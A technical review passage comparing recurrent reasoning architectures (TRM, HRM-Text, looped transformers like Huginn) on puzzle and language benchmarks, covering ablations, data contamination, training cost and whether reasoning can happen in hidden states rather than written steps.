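TRM works with three sets of vectors, each with 512 numbers per cell: the puzzle $x$, the current answer $y$, and a scratch state $z$. Jolicoeur-Martineau arrived at this scheme by decoding HRM's hidden states on a Sudoku puzzle. The slow state was the model's current solution, while the fast state did not correspond to any solution. On this reading, the model only needs to store the question, its current answer, and how it reached that answer, with no division into planner and worker.

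One segment, the unit after which training compares the answer with the solution, goes as follows:

1. The network $f$ updates the scratch state six times: $z \leftarrow f(x + y + z)$.
2. The same network updates the answer once: $y \leftarrow f(y + z)$.
3. The model repeats steps 1 and 2 until it has done three rounds.
4. One output layer turns $y$ into a grid, and another estimates whether that grid is correct.

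The network can do both jobs because the sum it receives includes the puzzle in step 1 but not in step 2. Suppose the current answer has two 8s in the top row of a Sudoku. During the scratch updates, each cell's vector can gain information about the clash and about which other digits would fit. The answer update can then change one of the 8s, and the next round starts from the corrected row.

Training computes gradients only for the third round. TRM otherwise keeps HRM's training over repeated segments, with the same limit of 16 segments. At test time, it runs all 16.

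| | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Two, with four layers each | One, with two layers |
| Parameters | 27 million | 5 million on Sudoku, 7 million elsewhere |
| Updates per segment | 6 | 21 |
| Layers per segment | 24 | 42 |
| Updates that the learning signal passes through | Last 2 | Last 7 |
| Forward passes per weight adjustment | 2 | 1 |

TRM doesn't need HRM's assumption that the hidden states settle at a fixed point, because the learning signal passes through a whole round. It also skips HRM's second forward pass, because it doesn't estimate the value of continuing. TRM adds a running average of the weights, which it uses at test time to reduce overfitting.

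Over 16 segments, TRM runs 672 layers, compared with HRM's 384. At roughly 60 steps per layer, the version of TRM with attention has an opaque serial depth of about 40,000. TRM therefore does more hidden computation than HRM, even though its network is smaller.

### Which changes mattered

Jolicoeur-Martineau trained TRM with and without attention. The version without attention uses a layer with fixed learned weights to mix information between cells. The scores are percentages of test puzzles solved, with two attempts on ARC.

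| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM with attention | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM without attention | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |

Fixed weights suit a 9×9 Sudoku because the cells that constrain each other are always in the same positions. On 30×30 mazes, the fixed-weight version needs 19 million parameters and solves none of them. So the best Sudoku score comes from a network that is built for one small grid size and can't process a longer input.

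The next table shows what happened on Sudoku-Extreme when Jolicoeur-Martineau changed one part of TRM at a time.

| Change | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 87.4 |
| HRM's halting method, with its extra forward pass | 86.1 |
| Separate networks for scratch state and answer | 82.4 |
| No running average of the weights | 79.9 |
| Four layers, with three scratch updates per round | 79.5 |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6 |
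| Attention instead of fixed mixing | 74.7 |
| Two rounds of two scratch updates | 73.7 |
| One state instead of two | 71.9 |
| Learning signal through the last two updates only | 56.5 |

The learning signal made by far the largest difference. With HRM's shortcut, TRM scores barely higher than HRM, so HRM's main weakness on Sudoku may have been how it was trained. Small differences in the table are less reliable because TRM's training is unstable. When Glass and colleagues trained it twice with a slightly modified recipe, the best checkpoints both scored about 88%, but the final weights scored 70.0% and 84.6%. Accuracy on the training puzzles kept rising while accuracy on new ones fell.

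Passing the learning signal through more updates does not always help either. Shakhvalieva and colleagues varied the signal's path in a similar recurrent model on their arithmetic puzzles. Two settings passed it through the same number of updates but placed those updates differently. One scored 99.6% on targets in the training range and 17.9% on larger ones, while the other scored 96.3% and 71.2%. A model can therefore solve nearly all familiar problems with a method that fails on many slightly different ones.

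The result most relevant to frontier models is that a larger network did worse. Four layers scored lower than two at about the same amount of computation, and replacing the feed-forward layers with a mixture of experts, a common way to enlarge language models, severely reduced accuracy. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects overfitting to scarce data but has no theory to support this. If overfitting is the cause, we can infer little from the result about models that train on trillions of words, because this network trained on only 1,000 puzzles.

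Work in 2026 went further in the same direction. In *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026) added training penalties that push the hidden state towards a stable equilibrium. Their model solved 93.7% of Sudoku-Extreme with 5 million parameters and 85.4% with 260,000. Sudoku evidently needs many steps of computation but very few stored weights. Shakhvalieva and colleagues found no consistent gain from giving their 13.6-million-parameter model more layers, wider hidden states or more attention heads. None of these experiments combined a much larger network with much broader data, so they don't show how the design would behave at the scale of a language model.

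### What the training method supplies

Like HRM, TRM trains on shuffled copies of its 1,000 Sudokus, with 1,000 copies of each. The copies teach the network that the digits are interchangeable, which a person would learn from the rules. To make them, a programmer had to know in advance which changes keep a Sudoku valid. A legal brief allows few such changes, because swapping two names can alter its meaning throughout.

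Data augmentation is easy to get wrong, even on puzzles. A maze can have several shortest routes, but Maze-Hard accepts only the one chosen by the program that generated it. TRM's code rotated or reflected each maze together with its marked route, but the program would often have chosen a different route for the transformed maze. Glass and colleagues found that training on these copies cut TRM's accuracy from 84.6% to 11.7%. When they recomputed the route for each transformed maze, accuracy rose to 94.5%. TRM's score therefore depended on learning the program's arbitrary rule for choosing among correct routes.

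Training on more distinct puzzles brings gains that shuffled copies do not. SFPRM, one of the related models Glass and colleagues compared, peaked at about 74% on Sudoku-Extreme when they trained it on the standard 1,000 puzzles. Its developers report 96.6% with 5,000.

On ARC, TRM keeps HRM's learned task identifiers. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) tests how much a TRM released by ARC Prize relies on them. The model's top answer was right for 40% of the tasks when it was given the correct identifiers, and for none when it was given blank or random ones. This is unsurprising, since the identifier is the model's only link to a task's demonstrations.

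TRM also keeps HRM's vote over about 1,000 transformed versions of each ARC grid. Voting helps if wrong answers vary across versions while right ones agree. It raised the score from 29.25%, for a single pass over the original grid, to about 40%. Extra recursion at test time helped much less. With voting, the score rose from 38.25% after the first recursion step to 40.5% after the fourth, and running six steps made no difference. The tested checkpoint used fewer scratch updates than the published model, so the exact figures may differ for other versions, but the pattern matches ARC Prize's audit of HRM.

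The results on Sudoku are again different. Glass and colleagues' single-state successor to TRM scored 85.1% with 8 segments at test time, 91.2% with 16, and 96.7% with 64, although training used at most 16. On this kind of problem, a recurrent model can become more accurate by doing more hidden computation, much as a language model does by writing for longer.

### How far the skill transfers

One network can learn several kinds of puzzle together. Glass and colleagues trained TRM on six types of pencil puzzle, all on 10×10 grids, using about 9,300 puzzles and partly solved copies of them. At its best, TRM solved 76.3% of the test puzzles, and their own model solved 84.7%. A single network for all six types is more general than a separate network for each, but both models were trained on examples of all six.

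TRM does less well outside the range it was trained on. In Shakhvalieva and colleagues' tests, it solved 98.8% of arithmetic puzzles with targets up to 101, the range used in training, but 36.2% of those with targets from 102 to 201. HRM solved 13.8% of the puzzles in that higher range. Their own recipe, which limits how far each update can move the hidden state and uses larger training batches, raised the score there to 71.2%. In the Game of Life, their model reached 66%, compared with 7% for TRM, and did equally well when it had to predict further ahead than in training. Some of the apparent limits of recursive models therefore come from how they are trained, and researchers have begun to fix these problems.

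### The gap on ARC-AGI-2

Progress on ARC-AGI-2 has been much slower. TRM's score of 7.8% is about nine of the 120 public evaluation tasks, and a retrained TRM in Shakhvalieva and colleagues' study solved three. Their own model scored 11.7%, and Glass and colleagues' model scored 8.3%. The Universal Reasoning Model, a looped transformer from late 2025, has a published score of 16.0% with one attempt, but a smaller version that Shakhvalieva and colleagues retrained scored 5.8%.

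Frontier models improved far more over the same period. By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, an ARC Prize result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. TRM's score comes from public tasks and Astra's may come from a different set, but that hardly matters when the gap is 88 points.

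Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the ARC models on four H100 chips for about three days. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same line as GPT-6.2 Astra, on 100,000 newer Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. That is 25,000 times as many chips, but the ratio of costs can't be calculated without knowing how long OpenAI's run lasted.

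TRM looks less economical when the computation needed for new tasks is included, because it has to train on each task's demonstrations before it can answer. Training for three days on four chips takes 288 chip-hours, or 2.4 for each of the 120 evaluation tasks. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) notes that this kind of training far exceeded the computing limit of the 2025 ARC Prize competition. The winning entry, which had to stay within that limit, scored 24% on a private set of tasks at $0.20 per task. GPT-6.2 Astra cost far more to create, but it can attempt a new task as soon as it reads the demonstrations, and OpenAI can spread the training cost over all the model's other work.

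These comparisons show that small networks trained on puzzles are not a competitive way to solve ARC-AGI-2, let alone to reason generally. They can't show that hidden reasoning is weaker than written reasoning, because the systems differ in almost every other way, including size, data and training. GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth too, so the comparison may not even be between recurrent and non-recurrent designs. The results also don't show that a TRM as large as Astra would fail. Nobody has published such a model, though enlarging the network while keeping the puzzle data has not worked.

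### From a grid to open-ended work

A puzzle grid suits repeated revision because its size is known from the start, so the model can draft every cell at once and then change any of them. A wrong entry also usually conflicts with others. As with HRM, each puzzle has a single accepted solution, so training can correct every draft by comparing it with that solution cell by cell. A report or a computer program has no fixed length, and a draft can be partly right in ways that such a comparison would miss.

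TRM also has difficulty producing varied answers. *Resample the Answer* (2026) points out that TRM starts from the same hidden states every time, so it repeats exactly the same computation unless something disturbs it. A later version, the Probabilistic TRM, adds noise to produce several attempts and uses the halting output to choose among them. Glass and colleagues list its Sudoku-Extreme score as 98.75%. Choosing one attempt works well when one is correct and the others are wrong, but a writer who asks for five different openings to a story wants five good answers. Some researchers have begun to build generative versions of recursive models for this reason.

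TRM also lacks abilities that have little to do with recursion. A network with 7 million parameters trained only on coloured grids has no knowledge of law, chemistry or programming languages, and is far too small to store it. It also takes in its whole input at the start, whereas a model using tools must issue a command, read a result it could not have predicted, and decide what to do next. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes a model that builds spreadsheets from source files, writes code and carries out scientific work in a terminal. ARC Prize's newer benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, requires a system to explore unfamiliar interactive environments, and TRM has no means of taking actions in them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the benchmark in the standard set-up.

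A developer could try to supply the missing abilities by putting TRM's recursion inside a language model. Rauba, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2026) ran a small test of this in *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models*. They made TRM predict one character at a time from only the earlier characters, and reset its hidden states at every forward pass. They compared it with an ordinary transformer and a looped one, giving each model the same number of passes through a transformer block. The table shows the percentage of characters each model got right on outputs of length 10.

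| Task | Ordinary transformer | Looped transformer | Adapted TRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100 | 100 | 11 |
| Reversing | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Addition | 80 | 66 | 12 |

The adapted TRM did little better than guessing, even at copying. Such a basic failure suggests the model did not train properly, so it is weak evidence about what the design could do. Resetting the hidden states also removed the refinement across segments, the source of most of HRM's gain on ARC. Recurrence itself did not cause the failure, because the looped transformer copied and reversed perfectly. Another recurrent model, which kept separate answer and scratch states but updated them without TRM's inner loop, was among the best that Rauba and colleagues tested.

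## HRM-Text: the hierarchical design applied to language

In May 2026 Sapient Intelligence released HRM-Text, a language model built from a fast and a slow module like HRM's. It has just under 1.2 billion parameters, more than forty times as many as the puzzle-solving HRM, and it answers questions on general knowledge, written passages and mathematics. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) reported scores close to those of open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, after a training run that cost about $1,500.

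HRM-Text shows that the two-speed design can work outside puzzles. It is much weaker evidence that hidden reasoning can replace written reasoning, because the model can still write out its steps and its developers recommend doing so for mathematics. Most of its efficiency comes from the training data and how Sapient used it, and an ordinary transformer can benefit from both.

### Two speeds inside a text generator

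HRM-Text writes one token at a time, like other language models. Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B*, the page that accompanies the released weights, gives the whole recurrent loop in a few lines of code:

1. The slow state $z_H$ starts as the vectors of the tokens so far, and the fast state $z_L$ starts from the same stored values for every input.
2. The fast module updates its state three times: $z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L + z_H)$.
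3. The slow module updates its state once: $z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H + z_L)$.
4. The model repeats steps 2 and 3 once more, and an output layer turns $z_H$ into probabilities for the next token.

Each module has 16 layers and works with vectors of 1,536 numbers. The eight module calls therefore apply 128 layers per token, using the weights of only 32. At the model's maximum text length of 4,096 tokens, Redwood Research's approximation gives 73 steps per layer (4 × 11 + 12 + 17), or an opaque serial depth of about 9,300. That is nearly five times the figure for Gemma 3 1B, but well below the open-model maximum of 17,000. HRM-Text does a lot of hidden computation between tokens for its size, but no more than some much larger models.

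Unlike the original HRM, HRM-Text receives its input only through the starting value of the slow state, not again at every fast update. It also lacks HRM's repeated segments, so it can't revise a token it has written. Those segments mattered most to HRM's results on ARC, so something else must make HRM-Text work.

HRM-Text also has no learned halting, so every token gets the same eight calls, although Sapient Intelligence (2026) claimed in its press release that the model adjusts its reasoning depth to the task's complexity. According to Wang and colleagues, the team left out the adaptive component to keep the design simple and regards it as future work.

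### Keeping the recurrence stable

Running the same layers repeatedly can make the numbers in a hidden state grow with every pass, and the learning signal can grow in the same way as it travels back through the layers. Transformers control this with normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. Each layer adds its output to a running total. PostNorm rescales the total after every addition, which keeps the numbers in range but weakens the learning signal in deep networks. PreNorm rescales only the copy that each layer reads, which lets the signal pass easily, but the total can keep growing.

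HRM-Text combines the two in a scheme called MagicNorm. The layers inside a module use PreNorm, and the module rescales the total once as it finishes:

$$z_n = \text{Norm}\left(z_{n-1} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \text{Sublayer}_l(\text{Norm}(\cdot))\right)$$

The second stabilising method limits how far back the learning signal travels. At the start of training, the signal passes through only the last two module calls, as in HRM, and this number gradually increases to five. When Wang and colleagues sent the signal through all eight calls, it occasionally spiked.

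The HRM-Text paper attributes MagicNorm's success to a backward path much shorter than the forward one, but the backward path covers five of the eight calls, so it is not much shorter. Later work suggests that the short path isn't essential. In *Mimir*, Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) describe a larger Danish and English model with the same architecture. They eventually backpropagated through all eight calls, after dividing each module's learning rate by the number of its calls that receive a gradient. Instability looks like an engineering problem that can be solved at this scale, though nobody has shown that the same remedy works in a model a hundred times larger.

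### Training on answers only

HRM-Text skips the usual pretraining, in which a model learns to predict every token of raw text. It trains from the start on pairs of an instruction $x_q$ and a response $x_a$, and the training program measures its error only on the response:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(x_a \mid x_q)$$

HRM-Text still learns to predict the next token, although Sapient Intelligence called its training conceptually different from next-token prediction. The model learns to predict only the tokens in the response, not those in the question.

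Because HRM-Text never has to predict the prompt, it can read the prompt in both directions, with every prompt token attending to every other. In the problem "A baker sold 12 loaves before noon and twice as many after; how many in total?", the vector for "12" can therefore contain information about "twice as many", which is impossible in an ordinary transformer because the phrase comes later. Response tokens attend only to the prompt and to earlier response tokens, so the model can still generate them in order. This arrangement is called PrefixLM.

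### Benchmark scores

Schneider-Kamp and colleagues tested the released model themselves, and their scores mostly agree with Sapient's. The table gives percentages. ARC-Challenge is unrelated to the ARC-AGI grid puzzles.

| Benchmark | Content | Wang and colleagues | Schneider-Kamp and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects | 60.7 | 58.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions | 81.9 | 82.2 |
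| DROP | Questions on a passage, often with counting or arithmetic | 82.2 | 78.1 |
| GSM8K | Primary-school word problems | 84.5 | 84.8 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 56.2 | 56.0 |

The two groups disagree far more about the models HRM-Text is supposed to rival. Ouro is a looped transformer trained on about 7 trillion tokens, and Qwen3.5 2B is a small conventional model trained on 36 trillion.

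| Model | MATH, Wang and colleagues | MATH, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues | GSM8K, Wang and colleagues | GSM8K, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text 1B | 56.2 | 56.0 | 84.5 | 84.8 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 22.4 | 51.6 | 78.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.2 | 55.7 | 53.0 | 73.7 |

Wang and colleagues found that HRM-Text led Qwen by 22 points on MATH. In tests by Schneider-Kamp and colleagues, that lead almost disappears, but HRM-Text stays well ahead on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues took the other models' scores from the original papers where they could and ran the rest themselves, while Schneider-Kamp and colleagues tested all the models themselves. This may explain the different results, because small models are sensitive to how a question is formatted and how a program extracts the answer.

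HRM-Text does worst at writing long text. On GovReport, which tests summarization of long government reports, it scored 25.4, the lowest of the 18 model versions that Schneider-Kamp and colleagues list. Qwen3.5 2B scored 31.5.

### How much the hierarchy contributes

Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary 1B transformer and a 1B HRM in three ways, with matched amounts of training computation. The table's last column averages all eight benchmarks in their comparison.

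| Architecture | Error measured on | Prompt attention | MMLU | DROP | GSM8K | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Everything | One direction | 40.6 | 38.2 | 48.4 | 35.4 | 41.9 |
| Transformer | Response | One direction | 47.7 | 54.2 | 69.8 | 47.0 | 57.6 |
| Transformer | Response | Both directions | 53.2 | 75.3 | 75.1 | 48.4 | 65.3 |
| HRM | Everything | One direction | 43.7 | 42.7 | 66.2 | 44.3 | 51.5 |
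| HRM | Response | One direction | 50.6 | 62.4 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 62.3 |
| HRM | Response | Both directions | 60.7 | 82.2 | 84.5 | 56.2 | 73.4 |

The two training changes raise the transformer's average by 23 points, and switching to HRM adds another 8. About three-quarters of the total gain therefore comes from changes that do not involve recurrence. Some of that gain may come from the model learning what an answer looks like, since the first transformer scored 40% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, which is worse than guessing.

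The ordinary transformer in the third row achieves much of HRM-Text's success against larger models. It scores 75.3% on DROP, above the 71.5% that Wang and colleagues report for Olmo3 7B, the best outside model in their comparison. On MATH it scores 48.4%, slightly above Llama3.2 3B's 48.0%. Sapient could have made a similar announcement about cheap training if it had released this transformer instead.

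Still, 8 points is a substantial gain for an architecture, and the gain appears on every benchmark. HRM also outperformed other recurrent designs and larger transformers trained with about the same amount of computation. The next table shows their DROP scores, including the score for RINS, another design that reuses part of its network.

| Model | Tokens processed in training | DROP (%) |
|---|---|---|
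| HRM 1B | 60 billion | 82.2 |
| RINS 1B | 60 billion | 79.9 |
| Looped transformer 1B | 60 billion | 76.2 |
| Transformer 1B | 170 billion | 75.3 |
| Transformer 3B, deep | 60 billion | 77.0 |
| Transformer 3B, wide | 60 billion | 74.0 |

The 1B transformer processed more tokens because it used less computation per token. On MMLU, one of the 3B transformers came second to HRM, with 56.7%.

It is less clear that HRM's advantage over simpler loops comes from having two speeds. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I*, ran a more tightly controlled test with models of 730 million parameters trained on 336 billion tokens. They replaced a looped model's single hidden state with separate fast and slow states, keeping the parameters and the number of passes the same. Scores rose by more than a point on three of ten benchmarks and fell by more than a point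 on three others. The largest change was a fall from 29.2% to 22.0% on MATH500, a subset of MATH.

Huang and colleagues, however, used one shared module for both states, while HRM-Text has a separate module for each. They had not finished testing separate modules when they published. Wang and colleagues compared the two designs using language models based on TRM, which also shares one network. At 0.6 billion parameters, the shared design roughly matched or slightly outperformed HRM on most benchmarks, but needed twice the training computation. At 1 billion parameters, with fewer passes to keep the computation equal, it trained unstably and reached only 67.6% on GSM8K.

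HRM-Text's benefit might come from a trade between stored weights and computation, with planning and the different update rates adding little. When a model divides its parameters equally between two modules, each call uses only half of them, so the model can make twice as many calls with the same amount of computation. This is one explanation that fits both studies. Comparing HRM-Text with a looped model that alternates two modules at equal rates would help test it.

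The later passes seem to affect the output. Wang and colleagues decoded the hidden state after each layer into a prediction of the next token. The prediction settled in fairly early layers in the ordinary and looped transformers, but was still changing in late layers in HRM. This is evidence that HRM uses its depth, though a prediction can change without any reasoning taking place.

### What the training data contain

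HRM-Text sampled 40 billion tokens from 176.5 billion tokens of public datasets. Most of the original collection was FLAN and Tasksource, which recast older language-processing datasets as instructions. The rest included rewritten Wikipedia articles, mathematics problems with solutions, textbook exercises and Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. The sampling program took at most 5,000 documents from each FLAN task to stop the largest collections from dominating.

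Other language models wrote a good deal of this material. Sapient uses the tag "synth" for examples with synthetic answers, including the rewritten Wikipedia articles and much of the mathematics, reasoning and textbook data. Two of the datasets, AceReason and OpenThoughts2, contain answers from models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. HRM-Text therefore learns partly from the cleaned-up output of models that needed far more data and computation than it did, and the $1,500 covers none of that earlier work.

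The data also resemble the tests. FLAN includes the training portions of ARC, BoolQ, DROP, HellaSwag and Winogrande, five of the eight benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' comparison. Using them is legitimate because the test questions are separate, but it gives HRM-Text practice in the exact format of those tests. According to Schneider-Kamp and colleagues, multiple-choice classification dominates HRM-Text's training data. They moved their own model, Mimir, towards free-form answers. Its first version processed about 430 billion tokens, seven times as many as HRM-Text, yet scored slightly lower on MMLU (57.5%) and ten points lower on MATH (45.8%). The comparison is imperfect because Mimir also had to learn Danish, but it suggests that HRM-Text's scores depend heavily on how closely its data match the benchmarks.

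Test questions in the training data seem to have mattered less. Wang and colleagues searched the data for runs of 13 or 20 tokens that also appear in the benchmarks. They found a significant effect only on DROP, and only with the shorter runs. About 38% of DROP questions overlapped substantially with the training data, but the model scored 81.1% on the rest, compared with 82.3% overall, so copied text can explain only about one point of its score. The search cannot detect paraphrased questions, which is a bigger limitation than usual here because other models rewrote part of the dataset.

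### The claim of a thousand times fewer tokens

Sapient Intelligence announced that HRM-Text used "up to 1000x fewer" tokens than the 4 to 36 trillion typical of other models. Wang and colleagues use an upper figure of 900, which is 36 trillion divided by HRM-Text's 40 billion unique tokens. But the 36 trillion counts all the text Qwen3.5 processed in training, including any repeats. HRM-Text processed 60 billion tokens, or each unique token 1.5 times on average, and its recipe expanded the smallest datasets to ten times their size. Counting tokens processed for both models, the ratio is 600 for Qwen3.5 and 67 for Gemma3 4B, which used 4 trillion.

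Even the corrected ratio compares models that learned very different amounts. Much of Qwen3.5's training text taught it things these benchmarks don't measure, such as programming. In Schneider-Kamp and colleagues' evaluation, Qwen3.5 2B scored 47.6% on HumanEval, a basic programming test, and HRM-Text scored 0%. HRM-Text also trails Qwen3.5 2B, Olmo3 and Ouro on MMLU, the broadest test of knowledge in the comparison. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge still depends on model size and broad data, and suggest pairing a small recurrent reasoner with an external store of facts.

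Separate evidence suggests that recurrence helps when data are scarce. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) compares a looped model with a 48-layer transformer after training on only 100 million words. With the same computation per answer, the looped model did better on BLiMP, a test of grammatical judgement. A developer running out of good text might value this. But HRM-Text's advantage over an ordinary transformer was measured in training runs of 60 to 170 billion tokens, and frontier developers need to know whether it holds at tens of trillions.

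### Computation and cost

HRM-Text uses fewer tokens but does more computation on each one. A forward pass makes eight calls, each using half of the roughly 1 billion parameters in the two modules, so it takes four times as much computation as one pass through an ordinary model of that size. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues found that Mimir generates text about as fast as a conventional model with the same number of applied layers, though it uses less memory. To match an ordinary 1B model's total computation on a problem, HRM-Text would have to solve it with about a quarter as many written tokens. Wang and colleagues do not report the length of its answers.

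The training computation can be estimated from the number of parameters, tokens and passes. A forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and the backward pass takes about 4. With 1 billion parameters, 60 billion tokens, four full uses of the parameters going forward and two and a half going back (five calls of half the parameters each), the total is:

$$\underbrace{2 \times 10^9 \times 6 \times 10^{10} \times 4}_{\text{forward}} + \underbrace{4 \times 10^9 \times 6 \times 10^{10} \times 2.5}_{\text{backward}} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{21}$$

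This agrees with the 10²¹ operations that Wang and colleagues report, and it is plausible for the hardware. Sixteen H100 chips running for 46 hours provide 2.65 million chip-seconds, so each chip would have to perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. That is around 40% of an H100's theoretical peak, which is typical for training.

At $2 per chip-hour, the same run costs $1,472, which the paper's abstract rounds to $1,500. The $1,000 figure in the publicity is less precise. The project's instructions, reproduced in bab321-AI's *HRM-Text*, a copy of the code repository, give the cost of pretraining as "~$1000" but list about $800 for a 0.6B model and $1,472 for the 1B model. The press release also gives the training time as one day, but the 1B run took nearly two. None of these figures includes failed experiments, data preparation or salaries.

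Wang and colleagues estimate that the conventional models they compared with HRM-Text used 96 to 432 times as much computation. At the same price and efficiency, that would cost about $140,000 to $640,000. The press release instead contrasts HRM-Text's training cost with that of models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The saving over the models in the paper's comparison is smaller but still large, and it makes experiments of this kind affordable for a university group.

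### Written steps in a recurrent model

Users can choose whether HRM-Text writes out its reasoning. Each training example carries tags for the style of its response, including "direct" for an answer alone and "cot" for a chain of thought. Sapient Intelligence recommends the direct style for classification and short answers, with a few worked examples in the prompt. It recommends the chain-of-thought style for mathematics and reasoning, but warns that the quality is uneven.

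The developers did try to move some of HRM-Text's reasoning into hidden states. To do this, they deleted the long deliberation that reasoning models write before their answers, wherever a dataset contained it, but kept the worked solutions that followed. The model therefore learned to explain a solution in steps, but was not trained on examples of exploration, doubt and restarts in text.

HRM-Text's recurrence may partly replace written reasoning steps, but the published results can't show whether it does. Wang and colleagues give only one score per benchmark, and they don't state whether the model wrote out steps or answered directly on GSM8K and MATH. A better test would run HRM-Text and the matched transformer on the same problems in both ways. If recurrence replaces written steps, HRM-Text's scores should drop less than the transformer's when both must answer directly.

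Mimir, like HRM-Text, was trained with two slow cycles of three fast updates each. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues changed the number of passes after training to test whether the design can do more reasoning in its hidden states.

| Slow cycles | Fast updates per cycle | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 46.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 81.1 |
| 2 | 3 (as trained) | 86.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 84.8 |
| 2 | 5 | 84.4 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.0 |
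| 3 | 3 | 0.5 |

Extra fast updates did not help, and a third slow cycle made the model's answers unreadable to the scoring program. Unlike some of the Sudoku solvers, Mimir can't use extra passes, so it can do more computation on a harder problem only by writing more tokens. Training with a varying number of cycles might change this, but as built, the hierarchical language models still need text for long calculations, for the same reason that ordinary transformers do.

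### Limits and successors

The released HRM-Text is a base model for further training. Its developers did not train it for conversation or tool use, and they report no results on agentic tasks. They also left out code datasets, which explains its score of zero on HumanEval. Sapient Intelligence reports that outside developers raised its coding scores from low single digits to between 40 and 50 by training it on about a billion tokens of code, so the architecture does not prevent it from programming. Reading prompts in both directions also complicates long exchanges, because the software has to treat each new user message differently from the model's own text. Wang and colleagues consider this an engineering constraint that standard systems can accommodate.

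Sapient has published results for only two model sizes. Going from 0.6 to 1 billion parameters raised MMLU from 56.6% to 60.7% and MATH from 51.2% to 56.5%, but two small models are too few to predict how the design scales. About three months after the release, a user on Sapient Intelligence's discussion page was still asking for an instruction-tuned version.

Other groups have taken the design further. Mimir has 1.78 billion parameters, and its updated version raised its scores to 67.4% on MMLU and 73.2% on HumanEval. It also had the highest average on English benchmarks among the models Schneider-Kamp and colleagues tested, some with up to 9 billion parameters, though the larger Qwen and Gemma models were still clearly better at mathematics and code. The result confirms that people outside Sapient can train a capable hierarchical language model. It doesn't show what the hierarchy contributed,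 because the group didn't train an ordinary transformer on the same data.

Qian, Gong and colleagues (2026) did include such a control in *LoopVL*. They retrained the language model with HRM-Text's code and an expanded version of its training data, then taught it to interpret images. They compared it with transformers built from the same kind of layers and trained on the same number of tokens. LoopVL beat two 4B transformers on five of eight image benchmarks and trailed them narrowly on the other three, while using about 15% less training computation. This is the closest result to an independent replication of HRM-Text's advantage over larger transformers. It does not separate the effect of the hierarchy from that of recurrence in general, because none of the controls was a simple loop.

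The largest extension, Xiaoye08's *HRM-MoE*, is also a base model. It is a sparse version with 5.41 billion parameters, of which about 1.19 billion are active for any token. Another extension, vonjack's *hrm-text-code-tools-sft*, adapts HRM-Text to code and tool use, but comes with no benchmark results or tests on agentic tasks.

Nobody has yet reported training a hierarchical language model by reinforcement learning, and Schneider-Kamp and colleagues list this as unexplored for the architecture. Frontier models learn much of their long written reasoning and tool use through reinforcement learning. Such training would also most directly influence whether a hierarchical model reasons in hidden or written steps.

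## Looped language models: how recurrence behaves as models grow

Looped transformers repeat a block of layers but don't have HRM-Text's separate fast and slow modules. Researchers have trained these simpler models on trillions of tokens and at sizes up to 54 billion parameters, so they offer the best public evidence on how recurrence scales.

The number of loops has fallen as the models have grown. Huginn, from early 2025, averaged 32 loops per token in training. Ouro used four later that year, and Loopie used two in July 2026. If extra loops stop improving results, looped models will do little more hidden reasoning than ordinary ones. The number could rise again if the problem is only that researchers haven't learned to train models with many loops well.

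### Huginn: four layers run 32 times

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, introduced Huginn, which has 3.5 billion parameters but only eight layers. Two entry layers $P$ turn the text $x$ into vectors $e$. Four middle layers $R$ form the loop, and two exit layers $C$ turn the final hidden state into probabilities $p$ for the next token. With $r$ loops, the model computes:

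$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 = \text{random noise}, \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The loop receives $e$ on every pass, so the text remains available throughout. Starting from noise makes the loop more likely to reach the same result from any starting state. At 32 loops, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

The number of loops varies randomly during training, with an average of 32. Most draws are lower, and a few are much higher. This variation lets a user choose the loop count after training. As in HRM, the learning signal passes back through only the last few updates, here eight loops, which is called truncated backpropagation. The entry layers still learn on every training step because $e$ also feeds into those eight loops.

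The first two full-scale runs failed. In the first, the loop mixed information between tokens until every token had the same hidden state. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so it predicted text equally well with one loop or 32. The third run worked after the team added more normalisation and cut the peak learning rate to a tenth. Every normalisation scheme had worked in small tests, so the problem appeared only at scale.

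The finished model improves with more loops, as these scores show. Guessing would score about 25% on each benchmark.

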